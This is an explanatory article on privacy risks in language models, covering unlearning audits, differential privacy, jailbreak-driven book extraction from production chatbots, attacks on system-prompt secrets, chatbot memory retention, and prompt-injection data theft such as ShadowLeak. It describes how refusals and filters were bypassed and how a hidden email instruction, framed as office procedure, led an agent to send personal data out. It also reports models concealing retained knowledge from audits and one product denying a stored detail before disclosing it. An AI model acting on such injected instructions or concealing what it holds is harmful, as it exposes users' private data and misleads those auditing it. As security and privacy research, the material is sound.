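This defence reduced the success of the attack it was designed for from 37% to 4%. But a variant that looked for words whose probability rose or fell sharply between layers still succeeded 20% of the time. A related defence, which spread the probability at each layer as evenly as possible over all words, reduced both attacks' success to about 2%. Neither defence did much to stop rephrased questions, which still recovered about 28% of the facts. Including rephrasings in the edit didn't help unless the researchers edited so aggressively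 that accuracy on related facts fell by about 28 percentage points.

### Testing whether unlearning worked

Unlearning has a similar problem. A simple method called GradDiff trains the model to minimise

(error on the text to keep) − (error on the text to forget).

The minus sign trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly, while the other term preserves the rest of its knowledge. Both terms measure only the model's output, so the objective doesn't require the hidden states to change.

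In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) prove that a model's hidden states can contain information about a fact while its output reveals none of it. The model's last step multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix to score each possible token, then turns the scores into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score does not change them. If moving the hidden state in some direction raises every score equally, information stored along that direction cannot affect the output. An unlearned model could therefore perform perfectly on any test of its answers and still hold the fact.

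That proves it is possible. To see whether it happens in practice, the researchers trained a separate decoder on the hidden states at each layer of models that had gone through unlearning. They trained each decoder on part of the material the model was meant to forget and tested it on the rest. In one example from a set of news articles, three unlearned versions of Llama 2 gave the wrong year for an event, but decoders reading a layer near the end gave the right one. The team found substantial leakage across tests on news and books, invented author biographies, and hazardous technical knowledge. In a separate test on the news articles, 75 steps of fine-tuning on a small part of the forgotten material restored much of the knowledge.

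A trained decoder might sometimes get an answer right by guessing. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, handle this better by comparing each unlearned model with one that was never trained on the forgotten material. They audited 398 public models, produced by eight unlearning methods and meant to forget invented authors. They ask each model about an author without giving the name, then check whether part of the name ranks among the top ten words at some intermediate layer. They count only questions where the model's answer doesn't reveal the name. On their scale, 0 is the level for the model not trained on the invented authors and 1 is the level before unlearning.

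The median score was 0.69, and 85% of the models scored above the never-trained level. For 73%, the difference was statistically significant. Scores varied widely by method. IdkNLL and IdkDPO both train models to reply that they don't know, but IdkNLL had a median of 1.00, so by this measure it had typically deleted nothing, while IdkDPO had a median of 0.59. NPO, which trains the model away from the original answers, had a median of 0. But the audit tests for the author's name and not for private details about them, so even a score of 0 doesn't show that those details are gone.

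Song and colleagues then fine-tuned some of the models on facts about a subset of the forgotten authors and tested them on facts about others. Models with higher audit scores recovered more knowledge and did so faster, but the scores did not predict which facts would return. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* similarly reports that models with more residual knowledge were more vulnerable to attack.

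These audits assume a strong attacker who has the model's weights and, in the fine-tuning tests, some of the forgotten material. In *Sleeping Secrets*, fine-tuning a model on its own guesses recovered almost nothing after unlearning, so having genuine examples may make a large difference.

Training a model until it passes the audit can hide information from that test without removing it. When Song and colleagues tried this, the audit scores fell, but attacks recovered more knowledge from the models than before. Reisizadeh and colleagues propose training the model against decoders at several layers at once. For the same reason, good results against decoders would not be enough to show that their method deletes anything. Its results after fine-tuning are better evidence, because fine-tuning is a different kind of attack. In the test on news articles, the method reduced recovery of exact wording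 by 61% compared with an earlier method built to resist such attacks, but recovery of the facts by only 19%.

### Removing duplicates and personal details before training

Removing duplicates from the training data is another defence, and one of the best supported against extraction, but most tests of it use a single attack on a single model. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2024) considered an attacker who combines several attacks across several models. It used the Pythia base models, which come in one version trained on the Pile and another trained on a deduplicated copy. The attacker had the text before each target passage and tried prompts of different lengths on models of several sizes and on snapshots from different stages of training. The attack succeeded if any attempt produced the next 50 tokens exactly.

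Removing duplicates from the training data reduced extraction for every kind of attacker. But the combined attack on models trained on deduplicated data recovered about as much as the best single attack on the ordinary models, so a persistent attacker could cancel out the benefit. This comparison slightly understates the benefit, because the models with deduplicated data were trained for about one and a half passes over their smaller dataset, while the others were trained for one.

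More and colleagues also tested 2,000 items of personal data from the Pile. Given the text before each item, the best single model produced the item within its next 100 tokens 22% of the time. With access to several training snapshots, an attacker got 33%. These rates are high, but few attackers would have the original surrounding text, and the models had no chat or safety training. The rates may also include items that a model could guess from the prompt.

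Developers can also remove the personal data itself from the training data. Email addresses and phone numbers have regular formats, so software can find most of them. Ordinary sentences that reveal someone's sexual orientation or illness are much harder to find, especially if the developer wants the model to know about public figures. If a filter misses something, deleting it from the data later doesn't help unless the developer trains the model again.

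Google filtered certain personal information out of Gemma 2's training data and took steps to make the model less likely to recite it, but the model still memorised a detectable amount of text.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy doesn't require the developer to identify the private data. It limits how much any single training example can affect the finished model, whatever the example contains. Suppose D and D′ are two datasets that differ in one example, and M(D) is the model that results from training on D, which depends partly on chance. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

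P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε (epsilon) means a single example has less influence, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. To limit that influence, developers cap the size of the adjustment each example can make to the weights, then add random noise to the combined adjustment. The noise hides a detail that appears in one example, but a pattern shared by thousands of examples remains detectable.

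The best-known language model of this kind is Google's VaultGemma, which has ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Suppose a ten-digit phone number appears in one of its training examples. Without that example, the model might produce the number in reply to a certain question with a probability of 1 in 10 billion, which is the chance of a random guess. With the example, since e² is about 7.39, the probability is at most

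7.39 × 10⁻¹⁰ + 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ = 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about 1 in 1.2 billion. The same limit applies to any question, however cleverly worded, and to an attacker who has the weights. Refusal training and unlearning offer nothing comparable.

The guarantee doesn't prevent a model from guessing. The model may work out Ines Varga's email address from the format used at Harrow Lamps, even if no training example contains her address.

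The guarantee also weakens quickly if the same fact appears in several examples, because the inequality applies once for each copy. With seven copies of the phone number, the limit rises to about 1 in 7,000. With ten it is about 6%, and with twelve it exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits anything. These are upper limits, and the true probability may be far lower. But the guarantee is weakest for repeated text, which is also the text that models memorise most easily.

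For VaultGemma, an example is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. According to the technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, although fewer than three was typical, and the guarantee treats each copy as separate. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in Google's announcement *VaultGemma*, explain that the model responds essentially as if it had never been trained on a fact that appears in only one sequence, but it can generally supply one that appears in many. They add that protecting all of a user's data as one unit would be better where developers know which data belongs to whom, but developers usually don't know this for text collected from the web.

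### VaultGemma's memory and abilities

Google released VaultGemma in September 2025. With 1 billion weights, it was then the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. Some developers apply differential privacy only when they fine-tune an existing model. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues point out that this protects the fine-tuning data but not anything the model memorised earlier.

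To test VaultGemma for memorisation, its developers gave it 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and compared its next 50 tokens with the original text. They found no exact copies and no near-copies, defined as differing by at most 10%. The ordinary Gemma models all showed some memorisation in the same kind of test. VaultGemma used the same data as Gemma 2, and its training settings imply about four passes over that data, which would normally increase memorisation. Part of the difference may be due to size, since even the smallest Gemma 2 model has about twice as many weights as VaultGemma. The test doesn't cover phone numbers or email addresses separately.

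Private training considerably reduced VaultGemma's ability. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11.2%. Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, scored 39.8%, and a GPT-2 model from 2019 scored 6.0%. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short description, VaultGemma scored 39.1%, below both Gemma 3 (61.0%) and GPT-2 (47.9%). Google says that privately trained models are currently about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. Gemma 3 has a newer design than VaultGemma, so the gap between them isn't entirely due to privacy.

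*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) examined what privately trained models write when they lack knowledge. The researchers had several models write encyclopedia articles and used software to check the claims against Wikipedia. On science topics whose Wikipedia articles dated from after 2020, those articles supported 39.5% of the claims by VaultGemma, which was privately trained, and 50.4% of Gemma 3's. The figure for GPT-2 was 39.1%, although its training had ended before the articles existed. Gemma 2, which had the same training data as VaultGemma but twice as many weights, scored 50.3%. The software often disagreed with human checkers. However, the human checks, which covered a different privately trained model, also found more false claims with privacy than without. A private model that hasn't learned a fact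 may therefore invent one instead of leaving it out.

In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model on invented facts to see how often a fact must appear before a privately trained model learns it. With ε of 13 or less, the model learned none of them, even those that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes. VaultGemma had a much stricter ε but still answered 11% of the trivia questions. This is probably because Google averaged each adjustment over about 518,000 sequences, which makes the noise small compared with a pattern that many sequences share. The experiment shows that private training can block facts altogether, but its exact thresholds don't apply to large models.

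Batches of that size are expensive. Google used 2,048 of its specialised chips. Sinha and McKenna advise developers to train a much smaller model, with much larger batches, than they would without private training. A company that wants to build the most capable model it can has a strong reason not to follow this advice.

### What each measure guarantees and costs

| Measure | Effect on stored information | Guarantee | Main cost |
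|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Can leave it largely in place | None | The model may refuse harmless requests |
| Editing and unlearning | Weaken it or hide it, and sometimes delete it | None, short of full retraining | Damage to related knowledge |
| Removing duplicates | Makes repeated text harder to memorise | None for the copy that remains | Processing of very large datasets |
| Removing personal data | Prevents storage of the items removed | None for items the filter misses | Loss of some useful text |
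| Differential privacy | Limits what any one sequence can add | A mathematical limit for each sequence | Much less knowledge, more false claims and more computing |

Differential privacy offers the strongest guarantee, but it works best with deduplication. If a phone number appears on ten web pages, differential privacy gives only a weak guarantee on its own, but if the developer first removes nine of the copies, the full guarantee applies to the one that remains. Deduplication also has small drawbacks compared with the loss of ability that private training causes, so it makes sense even for developers who won't accept that loss.

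Both measures have to be in place before training begins. Once a chat model is in use, its developer can only add refusals and filters, apply unlearning, or train a replacement. Unlearning is worth attempting when someone asks for their data to be deleted, and the better methods make the data harder to recover, but the developer still can't honestly promise that it is gone.

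## Prompt-only extraction from the chat models of 2025 and 2026

Most people who want data from a commercial chatbot can only send it messages, through the chat product or the developer's programming interface (API), and read the replies. They can't read the model's hidden states or fine-tune it. The repeated-word attack of 2023 needed only messages and replies, but developers have since blocked it and trained their models to resist many other prompts. Developers' safety tests and outside researchers both provide evidence on whether prompts alone still work, but the strongest evidence concerns books, not personal data.

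### Personal data in OpenAI's safety tests

Developers publish system cards that describe how they tested a new model's safety. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to ChatGPT, gives scores for eight kinds of disallowed content, such as hate, self-harm and help with crimes. None covers personal data, and the card has no section on privacy. OpenAI built the tests from difficult real conversations, including cases that its existing models handled badly, and measured how often replies stayed within its rules. GPT-5.6 Sol, the larger model in the update, scored from 0.765 for gore to 0.997 for non-violent crime.

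OpenAI did report a score for personal data in its system card for GPT-5, an earlier model. The version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers did slightly worse than o3, an older model. Another language model graded the replies against OpenAI's policy, so the score measures how often GPT-5 gave an answer it should have withheld, not how much personal data it had memorised.

OpenAI also estimates how often a model will break its rules in everyday use. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI replaced the final reply in past ChatGPT conversations with one from the new model, and estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would violate its harassment policy. A similar figure for personal data would be useful to someone worried about accidental leaks, but much less so for judging attacks, because few ordinary conversations resemble one.

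GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, resists jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which attacker models wrote a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. In a second test, the attacker could read each answer and change its approach. OpenAI ran both tests without the public product's filters, so a ChatGPT user faces obstacles that the tests did not include.

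Astra's improvement probably gives personal data some extra protection, because role play and staged dialogues work in much the same way whatever the attacker wants. It is hard to tell how much, because a request to finish a contact page may look harmless, while a request for help with a weapon usually looks dangerous once the model has interpreted it. OpenAI lists text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, among Astra's training data. These pages often include contact details, some of which may get past OpenAI's filters.

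### Thirteen books and four production models

Some developers also test their models for memorisation, usually by prompting with 50 tokens of training text and checking whether the model reproduces the next 50. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's report on Gemini 1.5 and Meta's on Llama 3 as examples. The ChatGPT results from 2023 showed that such a test can miss most of what a chat model has memorised.

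Ahmed and colleagues therefore designed a procedure for chat models and tried it on four production models between mid-August and mid-September 2025. The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. The team used only the companies' APIs.

In the first of two phases, the researchers gave a model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue. They went on to the second phase only if one unbroken run of words in the reply matched at least 60% of the short passage that came next in the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the plain request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused it, so the researchers used an automated jailbreak called Best-of-N, which makes random changes to the text of a request and resubmits it until one version works. They allowed up to 10,000 attempts per book.

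In the second phase, they repeatedly asked the model to continue until it refused, reached the end or returned an error, or until they had used up a fixed number of requests. They supplied no more of the book after the opening, so any later passage that matched the book had to come from the model.

The team chose 13 books. Earlier research had found that the open model Llama 3.1 70B had heavily memorised most of them. Eleven were under copyright in the United States. As a control, the team added a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the training cutoffs of all four models. The first phase failed for that novel on every model, as expected if the procedure measures memory.

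A copy of a whole novel will contain small errors, so an exact match is too strict a test. The researchers instead calculated near-verbatim recall:

near-verbatim recall = words in long matching passages ÷ words in the book.

Software finds the long passages by first listing the runs of words that the output and the book share in the same order. It joins runs separated by one or two words and discards any result shorter than 20 words. It then joins what remains across gaps of up to ten words and discards anything shorter than 100 words. Two 60-word runs with one wrong word between them add 120 words to the total, while an isolated run of 80 words adds nothing. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, the fine-tuning study, counted runs as short as five words, so its percentages aren't comparable with these.

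The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The costs are for the second phase only.

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Requests to continue | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage (words) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 480 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 31 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 171 | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
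| Grok 3 | None needed | 52 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |

Even GPT-4.1's longest passage, at 821 words, is far too long to be a coincidence. The longest passage Nasr and colleagues extracted from ChatGPT in 2023 was a little over 4,000 characters, or several hundred words.

*Harry Potter* was one of the most successful cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, and at least 32% of three other books. Most of the other experiments recovered 10% or less, which can still be a lot of text in a long book. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 reproduced came to about 3,700 words.

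### Refusals, filters and the disclosure period

The 4.0% for GPT-4.1 is a poor guide to how much of the book it had memorised, because the model refused to continue past the end of the first chapter. It sometimes accepted a request that it had refused a little earlier. When the researchers started again at the beginning of each chapter and retried after refusals, GPT-4.1 reproduced more text, so the refusal had hidden some of what it had memorised. This method took more effort, and the researchers had to supply the first sentence of every chapter.

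The results also can't be used to rank the four models, because Ahmed and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each one and mostly report the run that recovered the most text. The number of jailbreak attempts depends partly on luck, since the search stops at the first success. However, GPT-4.1 almost always needed more attempts than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, often 10 to 1,000 times as many, so its first refusal was probably harder to overcome with this jailbreak.

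In early trials, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes refused again partway through a book, but the team avoided this by changing how much text they requested at a time. In the final experiments, the model continued to comply for hundreds of requests after that first refusal. Its continued compliance fits the idea of competing objectives from *Jailbroken*, since a refusal would be inconsistent with the pages of the novel already in the conversation, but the experiments don't test that explanation.

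Google's output filter caused more trouble. At first, after a number of requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro returned an empty reply with a link to a notice about reciting copyrighted material. The researchers found settings and wording that made this less common, and retried when it happened. Grok 3 refused only once in the final experiments, partway through *1984*.

Ahmed and colleagues told all four companies about the problem on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before making their findings public. When the period ended on 9 December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems, but they don't say which. By then, Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat product.

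All four models now have successors, so these results describe the safeguards of late 2025. The same procedure may well fail on a model like GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI has trained more thoroughly against jailbreaks. As with GPT-4.1, that would not mean the model had memorised little.

### Contact details in other languages

*Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (Nazare, Profico and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether an attacker can extract personal data without using the language of the original text. It examined contact details that models had probably memorised from English web pages. The details came from the models' weights, not from the prompts. But the seven models were small open models with 1 billion to 7 billion weights, and none was a deployed chatbot.

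The team took 4,695 email addresses, 3,000 phone numbers and 9,005 Twitter handles from the Common Crawl portion of the Pile. It prompted the models with the 200 tokens before each item, in the original English or in a French, German, Italian or Spanish translation. An answer counted only if it matched the item exactly. To check that the models had not seen the translations during training, the team searched the web for 600 of them and found no exact copies.

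The table shows how many items three of the models produced.

| Model | Email addresses, English prompt | Email addresses, French prompt | Phone numbers, English prompt | Phone numbers, French prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 726 | 121 | 495 | 18 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 329 | 195 | 388 | 111 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 328 | 210 | 285 | 54 |

Every model leaked most in English, but translating the prompts reduced leaks much less for the multilingual Llama and Qwen models than for GPT-J, which was trained mainly in English. Leaks of Twitter handles fell least. Llama 3.2 gave 501 correct handles in reply to Italian prompts, 91% of its English total.

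When Nazare and colleagues prompted seven models in English, five of them leaked phone numbers at the highest rate, as a share of the items tested. GPT-J, for example, produced 16.5% of the phone numbers, 15.5% of the email addresses and 11.3% of the handles. Nazare and colleagues conclude that handles leak at far higher rates than email addresses, and email addresses at higher rates than phone numbers, but for the English prompts this ranking reflects how many items of each kind were in the test. Phone numbers did leak least when the prompts were in other languages.

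Changing the wording reduced extraction more than changing the language did, at least in the multilingual models. An English paraphrase of the original text recovered about a quarter to a third as many handles and email addresses as the text itself. A paraphrase in another language recovered about a tenth as many as the original.

The models' hidden states followed a similar pattern. The researchers compared the state at the end of each altered prompt with the state at the end of the original, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. For email addresses in the larger Qwen model, the average similarity was 0.68 for faithful translations into French, Italian and Spanish, 0.55 for English paraphrases and 0.42 for paraphrases in other languages. Similarity was greatest in the middle layers. This suggests that the model converts equivalent sentences into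 a similar internal form, from which it can retrieve the same memorised item. However, the evidence is correlational, and German prompts for phone numbers did not fit the pattern.

Some of the leaks may be guesses, because a faithful translation keeps names, web addresses and nearby numbers. Luo and colleagues found that most successful recoveries relied on such clues. An attacker would also rarely have the 200 tokens this method needs.

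The findings are more useful for testing defences, because a developer who checks refusals, filters or deletions only in English may overlook leaks in other languages. Nazare and colleagues cite earlier work in which facts deleted from a model in English typically survived in languages such as Spanish and Chinese. They also cite a test in which GPT-4o, a production model, was given book passages that researchers had machine-translated into languages with no published translation of the book. It named the title and author 69% of the time. Recognising a book is much easier than reciting it, but the result makes it likely that large commercial models can also draw on what they memorised in one language when prompted in another.

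### Invented records in a production model's prompt

In *PIG*, a paper presented at the language-technology conference ACL, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether the commercial models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, accessed through their APIs, would reveal private details. However, the details were invented, and the researchers put them in the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions to the model. The test therefore measures how well a model withholds private details in its prompt, not what it memorised in training.

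The system prompt gave the model the role of managing a small database of addresses, bank account numbers, passwords and similar records. A stranger then asked for one of the records. In half the tests, the system prompt also included a strict privacy policy. PIG is an automated attack that searches for effective prompts on open models, whose weights the attacker can use, and then tries those prompts on closed models. The table gives the percentage of requests that revealed the correct record.

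| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with privacy policy | Claude 3.5 | Claude 3.5 with privacy policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompts from earlier privacy research | 8.6 | 0 | 8.6 | 0 |
| The 29 attacks from *Jailbroken* | 100 | 37.1 | 40.0 | 0 |
| PIG | 97.1 | 77.1 | 85.7 | 31.4 |

The privacy policy helped against every attack in the table and stopped the simple prompts completely. The percentages for the two commercial models are all multiples of 1/35, which suggests each comes from about 35 requests. These percentages are good evidence that the attack often works, but not precise estimates of how often.

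In a second test, Wang and colleagues tried to extract Enron email addresses that models had memorised. This data came from the models' weights, but the test covered only four small open chat models, not GPT-4o or Claude 3.5. When the prompts included no example addresses, PIG overcame the models' refusals and got all four to produce something like an email address every time, but none of the addresses was correct.

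With five names and their addresses as examples, PIG got 41.0% to 62.5% of the target addresses right, depending on the model. Simple prompts with the same number of examples got 9.5% to 47.0%. As in the fine-tuning tests on Enron addresses, these rates don't show whether the models recalled the addresses or guessed them.

Counting refusals can also understate how much a model leaks. In one reply, Llama 2 gave out an invented access key, then apologised and said it could not share such information. On the database test without the privacy policy, a classifier labelled 77.1% of Llama 2's replies to PIG as refusals, although the attack had a success rate of 100%.

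Wang and colleagues had invented the correct record, so they could search the replies for it. Researchers who don't know the right answer often ask another model to judge whether a reply reveals personal data, and such judges disagree widely. In *PrivacyEvalClaw*, Nakka, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 125,000 replies to jailbreak prompts that asked five models for 70 kinds of personal information. They compared the judges with human labels on a sample of 350 replies. The majority verdict of 12 safety classifiers agreed with the human label 50.7% of the time, which was no better than chance. The best of five general-purpose language models agreed 80.3% of the time.

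Some of the disagreement was about what counts as a leak, such as whether advice on finding someone's address does. Even a reply that people label as a disclosure may be false. Nakka and colleagues asked the models for details about people from the Enron archive, but as far as they know, the archive did not contain those details. A high success rate from an automated judge is therefore weak evidence that a model has revealed anyone's real data.

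### What books can show about personal data

Ahmed and colleagues extracted most of a novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro for less than three dollars. A stranger's phone number may be harder to get, because a famous book is an easy target for several reasons.

The most important is repetition, since far more web pages copy or quote *Harry Potter* than list any one person's phone number.

Each page of a book that the model reproduces correctly also becomes part of the conversation and helps it produce the next one, which is why the researchers needed only the opening words. A phone number has only ten digits, which gives the model little to build on. The best prompt for it would be the words that came before it on the original page, which an attacker looking for the number usually doesn't have.

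Small errors matter much less in a book than in a phone number. If a model gets each word of a novel right 90% of the time, with the mistakes scattered at random, its near-verbatim recall would be about 90%, because the measure joins matching runs across small gaps. But a phone number with one wrong digit reaches somebody else, and a model that gets each digit right 90% of the time produces all ten digits correctly only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

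Finally, an extracted novel is easier to verify than extracted private data. Ahmed and colleagues compared the output with the published text, and even a casual reader would notice if the plot went wrong. A model can also write new text that resembles the original. After an accepted opening, GPT-4.1 wrote a version of *A Game of Thrones* with the right characters and events but no passage long enough to count as copied. A chatbot can invent a phone number just as fluently, and the person who asked for it may have no way to tell.

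*The Duchess War*, a lesser-known historical romance, was the only one of the 13 books whose opening none of the four models could continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 did not refuse any request in this phase, so they most likely failed because they had not memorised the passage well enough, or at all. This is only one book, but if a published novel can be too obscure for the procedure to work, most private individuals' contact details probably are too.

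The book results show that production models from 2025 had memorised long stretches of training text, and that prompts alone could extract it despite chat training, refusals and output filters. This makes it hard to argue that today's large chat models memorise too little to be a privacy concern. But the results can't be used to estimate how often the models leak personal data. They also don't measure how well the models refuse requests for it. Developers train for privacy and copyright separately, so a model that readily continues a novel may still refuse to give out a home address.

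## Private data in chatbot memory and connected accounts, 2025 to 2026

Extraction attacks on a model's weights expose people who appear in its training data. Chatbots now also hold a lot of information about their users. ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude keep details from one conversation to the next unless the user turns this off. With permission, some also read the user's email and files and open web pages.

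Unlike memorised training data, the private data in chatbot memory and connected accounts is stored outside the model, in the developer's database or the user's inbox. Software typically copies it into the model's input when it seems relevant. Deduplication, differential privacy and unlearning act on the training data or the weights, so they don't protect this data.

The attacker may also be someone who never speaks to the chatbot. Suppose Ines Varga, the invented employee of Harrow Lamps, asks her chatbot to summarise the morning's email. One message, from a stranger, contains instructions to look up her home address and send it to a website. This is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material that a model reads. Ines's inbox is private, whereas the personal data that New Bing passed on from web pages in 2023 was already public.

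### Why a refusal to discuss strangers doesn't help

Refusal training teaches a model to recognise requests for someone else's private data. But a chatbot should tell a user her own address, or put it on a delivery form, if she asks. The model therefore can't treat every use of her address as a warning sign. It has to determine who is requesting the address and where it will be sent.

That is difficult because the model receives Ines's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens. Goodin (2026), in *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, says the root cause is that models can't reliably distinguish a user's instructions from those in a document.

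The leak may not appear in the chatbot's answer either. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that opening a web page sends its full address to the site, which usually records it. If a chatbot adds private data to that address, the site's owner can read it. Ines sees only an ordinary summary of her email, and a filter that checks the summary would not detect the leak.

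Developers can train models to distrust instructions in emails and web pages, and this helps. Refusing to answer questions about a stranger is a different skill, so a model may be good at one and bad at the other.

### How FORGETMENOT tested five chatbots

The most detailed evidence on stored memories comes from *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), an audit published in November. It covered ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika. The researchers tested the chatbots through their websites because the developers' APIs don't include long-term memory. A safety test that uses only an API would therefore miss leaks of stored memories.

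The team invented two people and gave each 83 personal details, including identity numbers, addresses, illnesses, debts and drug use. They chose unusual values that a chatbot would be unlikely to guess. They revealed the details to free accounts in two ways. In ordinary conversations, the details came up during a task such as drafting an email, and the user never asked the chatbot to remember them. In the other conversations, the user pasted in a document containing a phrase like "remember this", then asked for a summary or rewrite.

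Afterwards, the researchers looked for the details in new conversations. They checked the page where users can view saved memories, asked what the chatbot remembered, and asked about each detail directly. They also tried indirect prompts, such as a task that required the detail or an urgent request to complete a sentence. They repeated the tests after deleting the chat history, and again after deleting the saved memories too. They collected about 3,800 conversations in June and July 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

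A response counted as a leak if it gave the true value of the detail in question. Wrong values didn't count, nor did acknowledgements that the chatbot had the detail stored. The leakage rate is the share of all responses that leaked. A language model that was given the true values scored the responses, and it agreed with human labels on 99% of a sample of 500.

Most of these results come from researchers asking each account for its own user's data, so "leakage" is a misleading word for them. When memory is on, the feature is supposed to recall such information correctly. The rates mainly show what data a product keeps and how readily it repeats that data, not how often a stranger could get it.

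### What the chatbots kept

The table gives percentages rounded to whole numbers. A detail counts as stored if it appeared on the memory page or in at least one answer to a direct or general question, with the chat history deleted. The last two columns give leakage rates for direct questions after ordinary conversations.

| Product | Stored after ordinary conversations | Stored after pasted text | Leakage with saved memories kept | Leakage after full deletion |
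|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81 | 84 | 35 | 27 |
| Gemini | 34 | 45 | 10 | 0 |
| Copilot | 40 | 65 | 25 | 24 |
| Claude | 31 | 47 | 10 | 1 |
| Replika | 59 | 47 | 26 | 13 |

Users can't see everything a chatbot has kept. After ordinary conversations, ChatGPT's memory page showed about 40% of the details, but direct questions revealed about 71%. Gemini and Copilot showed none of the details on a memory page, though both revealed some when asked. A user who finds nothing about their health on the page may still have health details stored.

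The products protected identifiers, such as names, phone numbers and passport numbers, better than other data. When a user pasted in text, Copilot acknowledged saving 10% of the identifiers but 100% of the sensitive events, such as divorce, bankruptcy and abuse. In response to indirect prompts, chatbots cited a privacy or safety policy in 31.3% of cases for identifiers and 4.8% for preferences. With all memory kept, leakage from direct questions reached 57% for sensitive events and 54% for harmful behaviour such as drug use. Software can probably spot an identity number more easily than a sentence about a miscarriage, as when filtering training data.

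Even the protection for identifiers was unreliable. Claude stored none after ordinary conversations, but it stored half after the user pasted in text with a phrase like "remember this". Such phrases are common in forwarded emails, so Claude could store identifiers this way without an attacker.

Direct questions revealed more than indirect prompts overall, the opposite of the 2023 results for ChatGPT and the Enron addresses. Indirect prompts usually had no refusal to get around, since the account belonged to the person asking. But some details appeared only in response to indirect prompts. For example, Copilot denied having a user's date of birth when asked directly, then disclosed it after an indirect prompt.

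### What remained after deletion

To test deletion, the researchers removed the chat history and saved memories through the products' own controls, then waited 48 hours. ChatGPT still answered 26.7% of direct questions correctly after ordinary conversations. Its answers included a specific bowel disease and a work visa approval, which would be hard to guess. Gemini's rate was 0% after ordinary conversations and 7.9% after pasted text, while Claude's was 0.6% and 5.0%.

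Copilot's results are harder to interpret. Deletion barely changed its leakage rate after ordinary conversations, from 24.8% to 23.8%, but lowered it from 33.3% to 1.9% after pasted text. It seems more likely that deletion failed or had not yet taken effect on some accounts than that it always left the same small residue, since the two results should then be closer. The test used only two invented people, so one such failure could change the average a lot.

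Jarin and colleagues also don't report asking the same questions on accounts that had never received the details, so some of the remaining leakage could be correct guesses about facts such as relationship status or alcohol use. The results are strong evidence that deletion can fail, but weaker evidence of how often.

In one experiment, the researchers prompted Gemini to send emails to a third party and counted a leak if an email included a detail that was not in the current conversation. The leakage rate was 31.9%, and 59 of the 83 details leaked at least once, including a home address, relatives' names and medical history. The rate for identifiers was lower, at 10%. The other four products didn't send the emails by themselves, so the researchers couldn't compare them.

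The Gemini test shows that stored memories can end up in someone else's inbox. But the researchers entered the prompts in the user's own account and assumed an attacker could get similar instructions into it through an email or web page.

### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

In 2025, the security company Radware tested an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which it describes in *ShadowLeak*. Deep Research browses and reads sources before writing a report, and can include the user's Gmail in its research. The attacker sent the user an email with hidden instructions. When the user later asked for research on their inbox, the agent read the email, found an employee's name and address in another message, and sent both to a website the attacker controlled.

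The user didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The data went out from OpenAI's servers, so security software on the user's computer or company network could not detect the leak.

Safety training stopped Radware's early attempts, in which the email plainly told the agent to send personal data to an outside address. The attack succeeded after Radware presented the transfer as authorised office procedure. Radware reports a 100% success rate in repeated tests of its final version. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports a 50% success rate for an attack email with the same wording. Radware and OpenAI may have tested different versions. Either rate is high enough for an attacker, who can send more than one email.

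OpenAI fixed the problem, but Radware soon found a way around the fix, which it describes in Radware's *ZombieAgent*.

| Event | ShadowLeak | ZombieAgent |
|---|---|---|
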